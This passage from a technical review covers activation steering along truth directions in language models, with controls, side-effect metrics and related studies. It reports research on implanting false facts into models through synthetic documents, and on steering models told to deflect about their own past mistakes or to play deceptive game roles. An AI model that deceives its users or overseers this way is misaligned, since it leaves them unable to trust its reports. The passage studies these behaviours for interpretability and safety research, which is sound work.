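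The values for entailed hypotheses fell and those for contradicted hypotheses rose, which is good evidence against a general bias. If attention had merely copied the pushed component from the premises to the hypothesis, both should have moved the same way. But the push may have made the model rely less on the premises rather than treat them as false. A model that ignored the premises would return both kinds of hypothesis to about 0.50, which would also lower the values for entailed hypotheses and raise those for contradicted ones. A fall of ten points from around 0.86 is too small to distinguish between these explanations.

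The push acts on the word "correct", so it may change what the prompt appears to assert about the premise rather than the model's own assessment of the premise.

Schouten and colleagues measured the outcome along the same direction that they pushed, and did not check whether the model's answers changed. Their experiment shows that moving a premise along a truth direction changes where a later hypothesis falls along it, so they conclude that such directions help mediate the model's inferences. But a change in a probe's reading may have little effect on what a model writes. Even real premises moved the model's own output by only 12 points on average, compared with 22 to 40 points for the probes in the table, so any effect of the push on the answers might have been small.

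### Changing one disc on an Othello board

The most thorough tests of how an edit changes a model's behaviour used a board game. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves in Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs. The training data contained only the moves, not the board or the rules. After training on 20 million random games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time.

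A nonlinear probe could read the colour of each tile from the activations, with an error rate of 1.7% at its best layer. To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers edited the activations until the probe reported a different state for one tile, for example black instead of white on E6. With B′ for the desired board and L for the probe's loss, each step of the edit was

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

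They edited the activation at the last move, at the fourth layer and every later layer. A single edit was unlikely to last, because later layers also draw on unedited information from earlier moves.

Changing one disc makes some moves legal, makes others illegal, and leaves the rest unchanged. These are the same three groups as in the Chicago questions, but here the rules of the game determine what each prediction should be. The researchers compared the model's top predictions with the full set of legal moves on the altered board, counting each missing legal move and each illegal one as an error. Over 1,000 positions that can occur in play, the edited model averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had stayed the same. Over another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59.

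A bias towards one move could not produce this pattern, and the model could not have memorized the right moves for boards that never occur in a game. Although the edits continue up to the last layer, close to where the model makes its prediction, they target the colour of a disc and contain no information about which moves are legal.

The original edit used a nonlinear probe, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that adding vectors works too. The model represents discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent, and a linear probe can read the board when discs are labeled that way. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), later work supports a two-step account in which the model updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find the legal moves.

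### Checking the next computation

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) applied the same idea to a language model. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state is a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. At one step, they changed the activation to encode the opposite bit but left the written token the same. If the model computes from the edited state, the next state it writes should be the result of applying the next move to the opposite bit.

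The model followed the edited state in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. When Shih and colleagues kept the edit and changed the next move, the predicted state usually changed to match, so the edit was not supplying one fixed answer. The equivalent test for the Chicago statement is to apply the same push in two runs and ask about the city's currency in one and its state in the other, because the push then has to produce different answers.

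Ordinary steering did not pass comparable tests. Shih and colleagues gave Qwen and Llama prompts with scrambled examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, then added a vector computed from prompts with correct examples. For comparison, they copied the activations of a correct run into the final token at every remaining layer. Steering achieved 54% of the effect of this copying in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the two runs. With vectors scaled down to that length, steering achieved 0.7% and 1.7%.

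When Shih and colleagues reassigned the answer labels, the unsteered models followed the new assignment, but the effect of steering did not reverse, and part of it remained tied to the old label. Strong steering can thus produce the target answer without changing the information the model uses to work it out, so a strong effect on that answer is not enough to show that this information changed. The vectors encoded tasks rather than truth, so the result doesn't show that truth directions fail in the same way.

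### Edited weights and unchanged consequences

Researchers who edit a model's weights have tested related facts much more widely. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits with several thousand edits. Each edit changes one fact, for example by giving the musician Prince a new sibling, and the benchmark then applies six criteria:

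- Logical generalization: the new sibling should have Prince as a sibling.
- Compositionality I: questions about the profession of Prince's sibling should have a new answer.
- Compositionality II: the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, should also have the new sibling.
- Subject aliasing: the change should apply to "Prince Roger Nelson" as well.
- Preservation: his existing sister should remain his sister.
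- Relation specificity: his mother should not change.

The evaluation included only edits that had worked on the target fact and test questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Even so, the weight-editing methods' average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66% across models. Accuracy on subject aliasing was at least 86.8% in every setting, but in GPT-2 it was 27 to 39% for logical generalization and 14 to 39% for the two kinds of composition. An edit can therefore carry over to a paraphrase while the model still gets most of the consequences wrong. This suggests that steering experiments should give more weight to the currency question than to the paraphrase. *ChainEdit* (2025) also describes logical generalization as the hardest category.

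Edits usually changed the model's responses to related questions even when it failed to answer them correctly. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 of LLaMA's failures on such questions after edits with ROME, a method that changes the weights of particular layers. LLaMA kept the old answer in 20.5% of them, avoided answering in 45%, and gave a wrong or irrelevant answer in 34.5%. A steering experiment that recorded only the probability of the expected answer would not distinguish these outcomes.

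Cohen and colleagues found that a simple prompt did better than editing the weights. They put "Imagine that" and the new fact before each question, and GPT-3 averaged 78 to 90% on the three parts of the benchmark. One sentence of instruction can therefore produce coherent answers, but such answers don't settle whether the model believes the new fact.

### Implanted facts under pressure

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways of making Llama 3.3 70B accept false facts. They wrote persuasive system prompts, edited the model's weights with AlphaEdit, and trained the model on 40,000 generated documents that assume the fact is true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web texts. One of the 24 false facts was that cakes should bake at 450°F, rather than the standard 350°F.

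The researchers gave the model tasks that depended on the fact but didn't mention it. The model wrote code for a smart oven, described safety rules in a commercial bakery, and estimated a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers. Prompting and document training both changed answers several steps of reasoning away from the fact. AlphaEdit often changed the model's answer about one consequence but not the others.

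Prompting and training on documents both succeeded, but the prompted model often gave up the false fact when the researchers told it to reason from first principles or had a second model argue against the fact. The model trained on documents usually kept it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to combine the methods by training models to accept facts supplied in the prompt. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the facts held up less well against argument than facts learned from documents.

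Document training was less reliable for obvious falsehoods. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The Chicago statement is probably closer to an obvious falsehood than to an obscure technical error, so inconsistent answers to related questions could partly reflect how much the model knows about Chicago. A steering study should also include less familiar facts.

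Slocum and colleagues also ran roughly the reverse of the steering test, changing what the model accepted as true and then reading the result with truth probes. After prompting or document training, the probes classified most implanted facts as true and the original facts as false, except for the most obvious falsehoods. Stricter probes, trained to separate implanted falsehoods from real knowledge, could still detect most of the implants. The results suggest that truth directions respond to the facts a model accepts, but they do not show that steering along those directions would change answers to related questions.

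Slocum and colleagues trained on documents based on a detailed description of a world in which the fact holds, including its likely implications, so some of the consequences may have been in the training text. A push along a truth direction, by contrast, contains nothing about Canada or its currency, so the model has to use knowledge it already has to change its currency answer correctly. A coherent result from steering would therefore be more informative, though probably harder to obtain.

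The detailed description also specifies details that a single false fact leaves open. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, the length of a year might change, or something else might keep it the same. Similarly, a model could make the Chicago statement consistent by placing Chicago outside Illinois or by placing Illinois in Canada, so the Illinois item is a weaker test than the plain negation.

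Edits to the weights are easier to test than steering because they last. A researcher can ask each question in a new conversation that never mentions the changed fact. Steering lasts for one run, and the false statement has to be in the prompt, where it can influence the answers even without steering.

### What recent steering studies measure

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have steered a single statement along a truth direction and then scored several related answers. Adarsh et al. and Sadeghi and Becker, for example, scored only the answer they were steering. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) examines related statements, but it reads the activations without changing them. It finds that probes trained on simple facts generalize to statements joined by "and" or "or", usually better for "and".

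*Stories in Space* (2026) comes closer to testing whether related answers change to match, because it steers a model along directions for emotions and also measures its belief in other concepts. Steering for sadness also changed the model's belief in anger, which the paper calls an effect on an unintended concept. But a reader might reasonably expect a sadder story to be angrier too. Because the same change can count as coherent or as a side effect, researchers need to write down the pattern they expect before they run the test.

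*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) steers models towards "yes" or "no" while they reason through a problem. When the answer flipped, the researchers had another model classify the reasoning, looking for invented support and for conclusions that did not follow. An answer that contradicts the reasoning before it suggests that steering changed little besides the answer. Invented support is harder to interpret, because a model can make up facts to fit a forced answer and still sound coherent. Asking about Chicago's currency in a separate run avoids this problem, because the prompt contains no forced answer for the model to justify.

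## Side effects on answers that should not change

If steering the Chicago statement also changes the model's verdict on "Paris is in France", the new verdict on Chicago is weaker evidence that the model uses the truth direction. Some side effects are almost unavoidable, so a researcher needs to know how large they are and whether they could have produced the change in the target answer. Most available measurements come from answer pushes. These act on many more tokens than a statement push does, so the measurements may overstate a statement push's side effects.

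### How a push spreads

Later layers read many features from the same activation. A push changes the score of a feature with direction u by α(u·θ), so it affects every feature whose direction is not at right angles to θ. When activations have 4,096 entries, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096 = 0.016, and a push of length 10 changes the score along a random unit direction by about 0.16. Features that tend to accompany truth, such as how familiar a statement is, can have a much larger cosine with θ. At a cosine of 0.3, the same push changes the score by 3.

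Later layers can also amplify the change. A component that grew by 10% at each layer would be 2.6 times as large after ten layers. How much a component grows depends on the rest of the text, so the same vector may have a large effect on one prompt and hardly any on another.

Large pushes also shrink the activation's original content, because Llama, Qwen and Gemma models rescale activations to a standard size before each layer processes them. Suppose a push is at right angles to the activation and 80% as long, which is the strongest push that Sadeghi and Becker tried in Llama and Qwen. The sum is √(1 + 0.8²) = 1.28 times as long as the original activation, so rescaling shrinks the original content to 78% of its usual size. With a push 10% as long as the activation, the original content keeps 99.5% of its size.

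Strong pushes can also move activations far outside their normal range. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3.6-27B towards honesty. At the highest strength, a fixed push moved the model's activations to about 50 standard deviations from the average for honest responses. Such activations are unlikely to have occurred in training, so their effects may not reflect how the model normally uses the direction.

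### Divergence on neutral text

A common way to measure the overall disturbance is to compare the model's predictions with and without the push on text that has nothing to do with the experiment. For a set N of neutral sentences, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence is

K = (1/|N|) Σₓ KL(p₀(·|x) ‖ p_T(·|x)), with KL(p₀ ‖ p_T) = Σᵥ p₀(v) log[p₀(v) / p_T(v)]

Here p₀ and p_T are the probabilities of each possible next token v after the sentence x, without and with the push respectively. K is zero if the push changes none of these probabilities. With natural logarithms, K is measured in nats.

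Suppose only two tokens are possible after a sentence, and the push changes their probabilities from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is

0.8 log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.4) = 0.230 − 0.139 = 0.091 nats

If the push leaves a second sentence unchanged, K is the average of 0.091 and 0, or about 0.046.

For a statement push, the neutral sentence has to come after the steered statement in the same prompt, as the related questions do. Otherwise the push could not affect the neutral sentence, and K would be zero no matter how much the push disrupted the rest of the prompt.

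### Dose–response curves and a side-effect budget

A dose–response curve shows how an outcome changes with steering strength. For small pushes, the effect on the target answer usually grows in proportion to the strength, while the divergence K grows with the square of the strength. K is at its minimum, zero, when there is no push, and a smooth curve is flat at its minimum. Halving a small push therefore halves the effect on the target but cuts K to a quarter, so a weak push that still has a clear effect is better evidence than a strong one. Comparing two directions can be unfair if one push disturbs the model much more than the other.

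Sadeghi and Becker set a side-effect budget, a fixed value of K at which they compare all directions. For truthfulness, the budget was 0.0013 nats in Llama and 0.0020 in Qwen and Gemma. In a choice between two equally likely tokens, 0.0018 nats corresponds to changing one token's probability from 50% to 53%. They steered at six strengths and estimated the effect at the budget by interpolating between the two strengths whose K values were on either side of it. They interpolated in √K because it grows roughly in proportion to strength. For example, if a direction has an effect of 0.2 at K = 0.001 and 0.4 at K = 0.004, its estimated effect at K = 0.00225 is 0.3, because √0.00225 is halfway between √0.001 and √0.004.

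As Sadeghi and Becker acknowledge, equal divergence on neutral text does not guarantee equal disruption of the task. They measured the divergence, K, on Wikipedia sentences and only for the next token. One push might barely affect such sentences but make the model answer "TRUE" whenever it is asked for a verdict, while another with the same K might slightly change word choice everywhere. K also doesn't measure how small changes build up over a long answer. It would help to also measure K on unrelated prompts in the same format as the task, such as a statement about Paris followed by "This statement is:".

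### The cost of inference-time intervention

Li and colleagues measured the side effects of ITI on Open Web Text, a collection of web pages. For pushes along different directions, the table gives the divergence and the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The last LLaMA-7B row is for the variant that steers individual entries of the heads' outputs instead of whole heads.

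| Model and push | Loss without push | Loss with push | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, random direction | 2.16 | 2.19 | 0.02 |
| LLaMA-7B, probe weights | 2.16 | 2.21 | 0.06 |
| LLaMA-7B, mean difference | 2.16 | 2.41 | 0.27 |
| LLaMA-7B, individual entries | 2.16 | 4.01 | 1.95 |
| Alpaca, mean difference | 2.56 | 2.92 | 0.61 |
| Vicuna, mean difference | 2.63 | 3.36 | 1.41 |

Steering LLaMA-7B along the mean difference raised its loss by 0.25, which lowered the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct next token by 22%. In Vicuna, which gave the most truthful answers after steering, this probability fell by more than half. LLaMA-7B's divergence of 0.27 is more than 100 times the limit Sadeghi and Becker set, although the two teams measured divergence on different text. Steering individual entries cut the typical probability of the correct next token to about a sixth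 of its original value.

Steering along the random direction caused less than a tenth as much divergence as steering along the mean difference. If divergence grows with the square of steering strength, Li and colleagues would have had to steer 3.7 times as hard along the random direction to compare the two at equal divergence.

Low divergence on one kind of text does not show that a model's behaviour is unchanged elsewhere. In the same paper, fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on truthful answers raised its share of true answers from 31.6% to 47.1%, with a divergence of only 0.01 and a slightly lower loss. But Li and colleagues alternated this training with training on Open Web Text, the same kind of text they used to measure divergence and loss. The fine-tuned model's multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA fell slightly.

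### What other measures add

Researchers combine several measures because each misses some kinds of damage.

| Measure | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence on neutral text | Any change in next-token probabilities | Whether the change is harmful, and disruption specific to the task |
| Loss on ordinary text | Worse prediction of real text | Gains on some tokens that cancel losses on others |
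| Accuracy on unrelated questions | Lost knowledge or reasoning | Changes too small to alter the chosen answer |
| Refusal rate | More refusals of harmless requests, or fewer of harmful ones | Changes in the answers the model still gives |
| Informativeness | More replies such as "I have no comment" | Informative answers that are wrong |
| Judged fluency | Broken or repetitive text | Fluent falsehoods, and errors by the judge |

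*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) proposes 15 metrics that cover much of this range. They measure side effects on language quality, general abilities, and safety and reliability. The tests of general abilities include MMLU, mathematics problems and IFEval, which measures how well a model follows explicit instructions. These metrics can detect general damage, but they would not show that a push had changed the verdict on one unrelated statement, so the test for Chicago still needs its own unrelated statements.

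### Fluent text from a damaged model

Herbster and colleagues show why fluency alone is not enough. Their system prompt (the standing instructions given before a conversation) assigns the model a role and describes a mistake it made earlier, such as missing a security flaw in code. It then instructs the model either to report the mistake truthfully or to deflect. They steered Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty when it had been instructed to deflect, and had another language model score the replies for honesty and coherence.

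They compared three kinds of push. The fixed push adds the same vector to every token. The other two act only on tokens whose position along the unit direction v̂, given by ρ = h·v̂, falls below the probe's boundary m between honest and dishonest responses. One moves such tokens to a target position s:

h′ = h + (s − ρ)v̂

The other reflects them across the boundary, by an amount that depends on the strength α:

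h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂

With α = 1, a token one unit below the boundary moves to its mirror image, one unit above. Herbster and colleagues used α = 4 for honesty, which moves the same token to seven units above the boundary, six units past the mirror image.

| Condition | Honesty (0–100) | Coherence (0–100) | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to be honest, no push | 93 | 95 | 82.2%* |
| Told to deflect, no push | 24 | 94 | n/a |
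| Told to deflect, fixed push | 75 | 89 | about 69% |
| Told to deflect, target push | 77 | 87 | 65.8% |
| Told to deflect, mirror push | 62 | 89 | 78.9% |

*The MMLU figures come from a separate test on exam questions, and the figure marked with an asterisk is the unsteered model's accuracy.

The three pushes look almost equally harmless when judged by coherence, partly because Herbster and colleagues chose settings with at least 90% of the coherence of the model told to be honest. But the fixed push lowered exam scores by about 13 percentage points and the target push by about 16, whereas the mirror push lowered them by only about 3. A model can therefore write fluently after losing much of its ability to answer factual questions. This is a serious side effect for a test of truth directions, because the related questions about Chicago depend on knowledge such as which currency Canada uses.

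The target push did so much damage because many tokens in ordinary exam questions fell below the honesty boundary, although they had nothing to do with lying, and the method moved them all the way to the target. Qwen3.6-27B did not have this problem, so a push can be selective in one model but not in another.

Steering also did damage that a test scoring only one short reply would miss. Over ten turns of conversation, coherence declined under a fixed push towards compassion but not under the other two methods. The fixed push also made the model repeat itself the most, in both compassion and honesty steering.

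### Readout, behaviour and coherence at seven strengths

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, from October 2026, shows how much a full dose–response curve can reveal. Bajwa and Poesio steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at seven strengths, from −2 to +2. A strength of 1 moves the average activation without the behaviour to the average with it, and they applied the push at five consecutive layers. They recorded three outcomes:

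- The readout is an NIE based on a yes-or-no question about whether the assistant in a given transcript shows the behaviour.
- Judged behaviour is a score from 1 to 10 for how strongly the model's own replies show it.
- Judged coherence is a score from 1 to 10 for how fluent and sensible those replies are.

The table shows results for the mean difference on two sets of prompts unlike the training data. In the deception set, the model plays characters who have a reason to lie. In the sycophancy set, a user who claims to be a mathematics professor states an incorrect sum.

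| Outcome | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception: readout | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.03 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Deception: behaviour | 7.96 | 6.46 | 6.17 | 6.71 | 7.33 | 7.12 | 6.71 |
| Deception: coherence | 2.96 | 5.71 | 5.50 | 6.25 | 6.62 | 6.83 | 4.12 |
| Sycophancy: readout | −1.11 | −1.11 | −0.44 | 0 | 0.22 | −0.92 | 0.40 |
| Sycophancy: behaviour | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 9.42 | 1.00 |
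| Sycophancy: coherence | 1.00 | 2.08 | 8.46 | 8.17 | 9.21 | 4.17 | 1.00 |

The replies scored highest for deception at −2, where steering pushed away from deception. They were also least coherent there, so the judge may have scored garbled text as deceptive. At +2, the readout moved in the expected direction, but the replies were no more deceptive than without steering.

The sycophancy results are even more erratic. The push had hardly any effect at +0.5. At +1 it made the model almost completely sycophantic, but coherence halved and the readout moved away from sycophancy. At +2 the sycophancy was gone and the text was incoherent. Testing only +1 would miss this pattern. A direction that controlled sycophancy should produce a steadier rise.

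The same study's curve for treating a situation as high-stakes is more convincing. On prompts like those in the training data, the behaviour score rose steadily from 2.46 at a steering strength of −2 to 4.08 at 0 and 5.88 at +1. Coherence was slightly higher at +1 than without steering. The score reached 7.54 at +2, but coherence fell, so the results up to +1 are better evidence.

The coherence scores do not show whether steering disrupted the readout, because Bajwa and Poesio steered only the transcript for the readout but every token of the prompt and answer for the replies. The scores are also noisy, since each averages 24 replies and nobody checked the judge against human ratings. On a smaller deception set, coherence rose from 5.08 without steering to 8.71 at +1, which is hard to explain by disruption.

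### Side effects differ between models and methods

A push that is harmless in one model may not be harmless in another. A push of 10% of the activation's length disturbed neutral text about 100 times as much in Gemma as in Llama or Qwen, so Sadeghi and Becker used pushes of only 1% in Gemma.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures how steering one behaviour affects others in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. For each behaviour, the study finds how strongly it can be steered before the text degrades, then estimates the slope of every other behaviour's score against steering strength. Because the slope uses the whole dose–response curve, it is less sensitive to one odd result than a comparison at a single strength. The study steers only behaviours whose own score responds in the expected direction, which left 52, 52 and 47 in the three models. It also uses several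 kinds of prompt, because a side effect can appear only where the affected behaviour can occur. Similarly, a set of unrelated questions made up only of easy facts about capitals could miss damage to arithmetic.

Side effects also depend on the method used to find the direction. *SteeringSafety* (2025) compares methods by dividing their effect on the target behaviour by their effects on other behaviours. It tested two methods for reducing extrinsic hallucinations (false claims not based on the prompt's text) in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering along a direction from principal component analysis, which finds where activations vary most, reduced intrinsic hallucinations (claims that contradict the prompt's text), while a mean-difference method increased them. The change in intrinsic hallucinations therefore can't simply result from having fewer extrinsic ones.

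Side effects may also depend on what a model has learned. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), steering a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B towards one behaviour also produced a second behaviour, which did not appear when the model was steered without that fine-tuning. The evidence is limited because each condition had only ten questions, but it is a reason to repeat the side-effect measurements after any further training.

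### Three ways side effects weaken the causal claim

The simplest alternative explanation for a changed answer is that the push disrupted the model. Herbster and colleagues tested their honesty direction in Among Us, a game in which impostors have to deceive crewmates. Steering only the impostors raised the crewmates' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target push and to 80% with the mirror push. They argue that the impostors lost because they had become honest, and that these methods cause no measurable loss of ability. But the target push along the same direction had lowered the same model's MMLU score by 16 points, so those impostors may also have played worse. The 80% result is better evidence because the mirror push did much less damage.

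A push can also change an answer by changing another feature. When Herbster and colleagues applied the fixed push only to the tokens of Llama's reply, honesty reached 38, compared with 75 when they also steered the prompt. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the influence of the system prompt, which told the model to deflect. The direction may therefore have affected how closely the model followed its instructions rather than how honest it was. Giving the model a harmless instruction, such as to answer in French, would help test whether the push makes it less likely to follow that too. General measures of damage might not detect this, because a model that ignores one instruction can still write well and get facts right.

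The third possibility is that the push changes the format of the answer. At high strengths, the fixed push towards compassion lengthened Llama's replies from about 360 to about 1,000 tokens, and a longer reply has more room for whatever the judge is scoring. The same kind of push reduced MMLU accuracy to below 25%, the level expected from guessing among four options. The model may have lost its knowledge or stopped answering in the required form. In the Chicago test, a push might make the model start its reply with "Yes" or "That" instead of TRUE or FALSE. Researchers can detect this by reporting P(TRUE) + P(FALSE). If the sum falls from 0.95 to 0.30, the difference between the two probabilities no longer measures the verdict well.

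These explanations need different checks. Steering less strongly may avoid disrupting the model, but it can still change another feature. Using a new answer format would not reveal that steering had made the model ignore its instructions. Comparing the direction with random and rival directions helps narrow down the explanation.

### Telling consequences from side effects

An additional change may not be a side effect, because a real change of belief should alter many answers. If Chicago were in Canada, Houston would be the third-largest city in the United States, and a flight from Chicago to New York would be international. Steering that changed only the answer about the steered statement would be less convincing evidence of a change of belief than steering that changed these answers as well. Counting changed answers therefore can't distinguish a coherent change from damage.

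Researchers can separate consequences from side effects by writing down their predictions before they steer. For each question, they would state whether the probability of TRUE should rise, fall or stay the same. They should separately list questions without a clear prediction, such as whether Illinois is in Canada too, and not count those answers for or against the hypothesis. Otherwise, they could easily explain a surprising answer about Houston as a consequence and an equally surprising one about Paris as noise.

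To help make these predictions, the researcher could ask the unsteered model to imagine that Chicago is in Canada and record which answers change. If steering changes an answer that this instruction did not, the change is probably a side effect. The model can miss real consequences of an imagined fact, so a person should check the list of changed answers before the steering experiment begins.

For the unrelated questions, a simple measure is the average size of the change in the probability of TRUE, ignoring its sign:

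U = (1/m) Σ|Δⱼ|

Here m is the number of unrelated questions and Δⱼ is the change on question j. If the push raises one probability by 0.20 and lowers another by 0.20, the ordinary average change is zero, but U is 0.20. The researcher should set the largest acceptable U in advance and report the largest single change, since one badly affected answer may barely change an average over a hundred questions.

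Limits set in advance are useful partly because they can produce awkward results. Sadeghi and Becker predicted that steering towards "unknown" would correct fewer than 10% of the errors on questions that the model had answered correctly in another sample. In Llama it corrected 11%, so the prediction failed by their own rule, even though the limit corresponded to only seven questions. If they had chosen the limit afterwards, they could have set it at 15% and reported a success.

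## Other explanations for a successful push, and the controls that test them

A push along a truth direction can flip a verdict even if the model does not use that direction to represent truth. Any push of that size might do the same, or the direction might encode something that usually accompanies truth, such as how predictable a statement is. The push might also make the model more likely to output the word TRUE, or change the output through a pathway the model does not normally use. These explanations predict different results, so researchers can test each with its own control.

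### Random directions and shuffled labels

The simplest control is to push equally hard along a random direction. Matching the two pushes by length tests whether any push of that size would flip the verdict. Sadeghi and Becker instead held their random push on PopQA to the same limit on side effects as the real one, which tests whether any equally disruptive push would flip it. A random vector may have to be much longer than a truth direction to disturb neutral text as much, so the two comparisons can give different answers, and both are worth reporting.

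One random direction is not enough of a control, because a truth direction that is no better than random would still beat all k random directions by luck with probability 1/(k + 1). That is 20% for four directions and 5% for 19. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) uses four matched random controls for each direction it swaps, and fixes which cases to analyse before examining the edited outputs. Four controls can be enough when a study pools many swaps, but not when it tests a single truth direction.

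Random directions are also a weak control. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a random vector mostly points along directions where they vary little, so adding it may have little effect on later layers. A stricter control keeps the same statements and formula but assigns the labels "true" and "false" at random before computing the direction. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which steers a model's judgments of social scenarios, uses both controls and matches them to the real direction in layer, prediction step, strength, sign and length. If the direction is a difference between means, the researcher has to lengthen the shuffled vector to match the real direction's length, because two random groups of statements have almost the same average activation.

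### Likelihood and familiarity

Shuffling the labels also destroys any correlation they have with likelihood, so a likelihood direction would pass this control as easily as a truth direction would. Marks and Tegmark found that steering along a direction for likely text partly reversed a model's verdicts, which makes likelihood a serious alternative explanation.

A stricter control uses statements whose truth and likelihood conflict. "The city of Paris is not in Japan" is true but unlikely as text, while "The city of Paris is not in France" is false but likely, because the model gives France the highest probability in that position. Subtracting the mean activation for many such false statements from the mean for the true ones gives a direction that points towards truth and away from likelihood. A researcher can then add this direction to the model's activations while it judges a wrong Spanish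 translation. The verdict should move towards TRUE if the model relies on truth and towards FALSE if it relies on likelihood.

This control works only at layers where affirmative and negated statements share a truth direction. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that the truth directions for affirmative and negated city statements are opposite in early layers, roughly perpendicular around layer 12, and similar in later layers. Bayat Makou and colleagues steered layers 8 to 14 of this model when they repeated the experiment, so a direction from negated statements might fail in some of those layers for reasons unrelated to likelihood.

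Another option is to remove the likelihood component from the truth direction. With ℓ for the likely-text direction, scaled to length 1, the remainder is

θ⊥ = θ − (θ·ℓ)ℓ

If the truth direction θ and the likelihood direction ℓ have a cosine of 0.6, removing θ's component along ℓ leaves a remainder 80% as long as θ. If steering along this remainder flips about as many verdicts as steering along θ at the same level of side effects, the overlap with likelihood explains little of the result.

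Testing whether familiarity explains a successful push requires statements about things the model has never encountered. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* includes thousands of them, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", in which both names are invented. Subtracting the average activation on statements about invented cities from the average on statements about real ones, half true and half false, gives a familiarity direction to push along as a control. The same study found that mean-difference probes often confidently classify statements about invented things as true or false, so a high truth score is poor evidence that the model knows anything about the statement.

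### Successful recall

A truth direction could also encode whether the model has retrieved a stored fact. After "Chicago is in", the model may retrieve "the United States", and the activation may show that the retrieval succeeded. In the subtitle of *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) similarly claim that internal states "mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness". Sadeghi and Becker list the paper among studies of confident errors and of hallucinations driven by association.

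A model can firmly recall a false answer, for example by always placing a little-known town in the same wrong country. A recall direction, unlike a truth direction, would group such answers with correct ones. Results from Sadeghi and Becker fit this pattern, since their probe for "no correct answer" flagged uncertain errors 21 to 32 percentage points more often than confident errors. However, most of the examples that defined "no correct answer" were abstentions, and the probe separated the two kinds of error no better than the model's uncertainty about its first answer token did.

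Distinguishing a direction that tracks recall from one that tracks what the model treats as true requires statements such as "The city of Chicago is not in the United States", where the model retrieves the right country but should still reject the statement. A truth direction should give this statement a low score, and a recall direction should give it a high one. Confident errors cannot separate the two, because the model presumably treats them as true.

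The model is unlikely to have stored the fact that sixty-one is larger than fifty-four. Marks and Tegmark computed a direction from numerical comparisons like this one, and steering along it flipped many of the model's verdicts on Spanish translations. This is some evidence that recall is not the whole explanation.

### Reversed labels

To check whether a push simply favours the word TRUE, a researcher can reverse the labels by telling the model to answer FALSE for true statements and TRUE for false ones. Let E be the change in the log-odds of the word TRUE under the usual labels and E_R the change under reversed labels. If t is the effect on the model's treatment of the statement and b is the bias towards the word, then

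E = b + t and E_R = b − t

so t = (E − E_R)/2 and b = (E + E_R)/2. A push that changes the log-odds by +3 under the usual labels and −2 under reversed labels has a truth effect of 2.5 and a word bias of 0.5. If the changes are +3 and +2, the values are the other way round, and most of the apparent success comes from the word.

The calculation assumes that the model applies both sets of labels equally well. Suppose it reverses the labels correctly for only 60% of statements and uses the ordinary labels for the rest. The expected change is then E_R = b − 0.2t. With t = 2.5 and b = 0.5, E_R is 0, and the formulas wrongly give 1.5 for both the truth effect and the bias.

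Models have trouble with changed answer labels. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, shuffling the numbers that stood for the answer options tended to make chat models less accurate at judging statements about cities. The researcher should therefore first measure how often the unsteered model uses the reversed labels correctly, and add a few labelled examples to the prompt if it often gets them wrong. Randomly assigned letters are another option, and they avoid making the model write "TRUE" for something false. When Shih and colleagues reassigned the answer labels, the steering vectors they tested failed, although those vectors encoded tasks rather than truth.

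### Differences between differences

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use a design in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that removes several unwanted effects at once. They give a model an unfinished statement, such as "The city of Riga is in", and push at its last token. They then measure how much this changes the log-probability of the correct ending, "Latvia", and of a random ending with the same number of tokens. They do this once for a push towards true and once for an equal push the other way, which gives four measurements. An invented example:

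| Push | Correct ending | Random ending |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +0.50 | +0.20 |
| Negative | −0.40 | −0.10 |

Switching from the negative to the positive push raises the log-probability of the correct ending by 0.90 and that of the random ending by 0.30. The design is called difference-in-differences because the result is the difference between these two differences, 0.60. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad estimate it over many statements with a regression:

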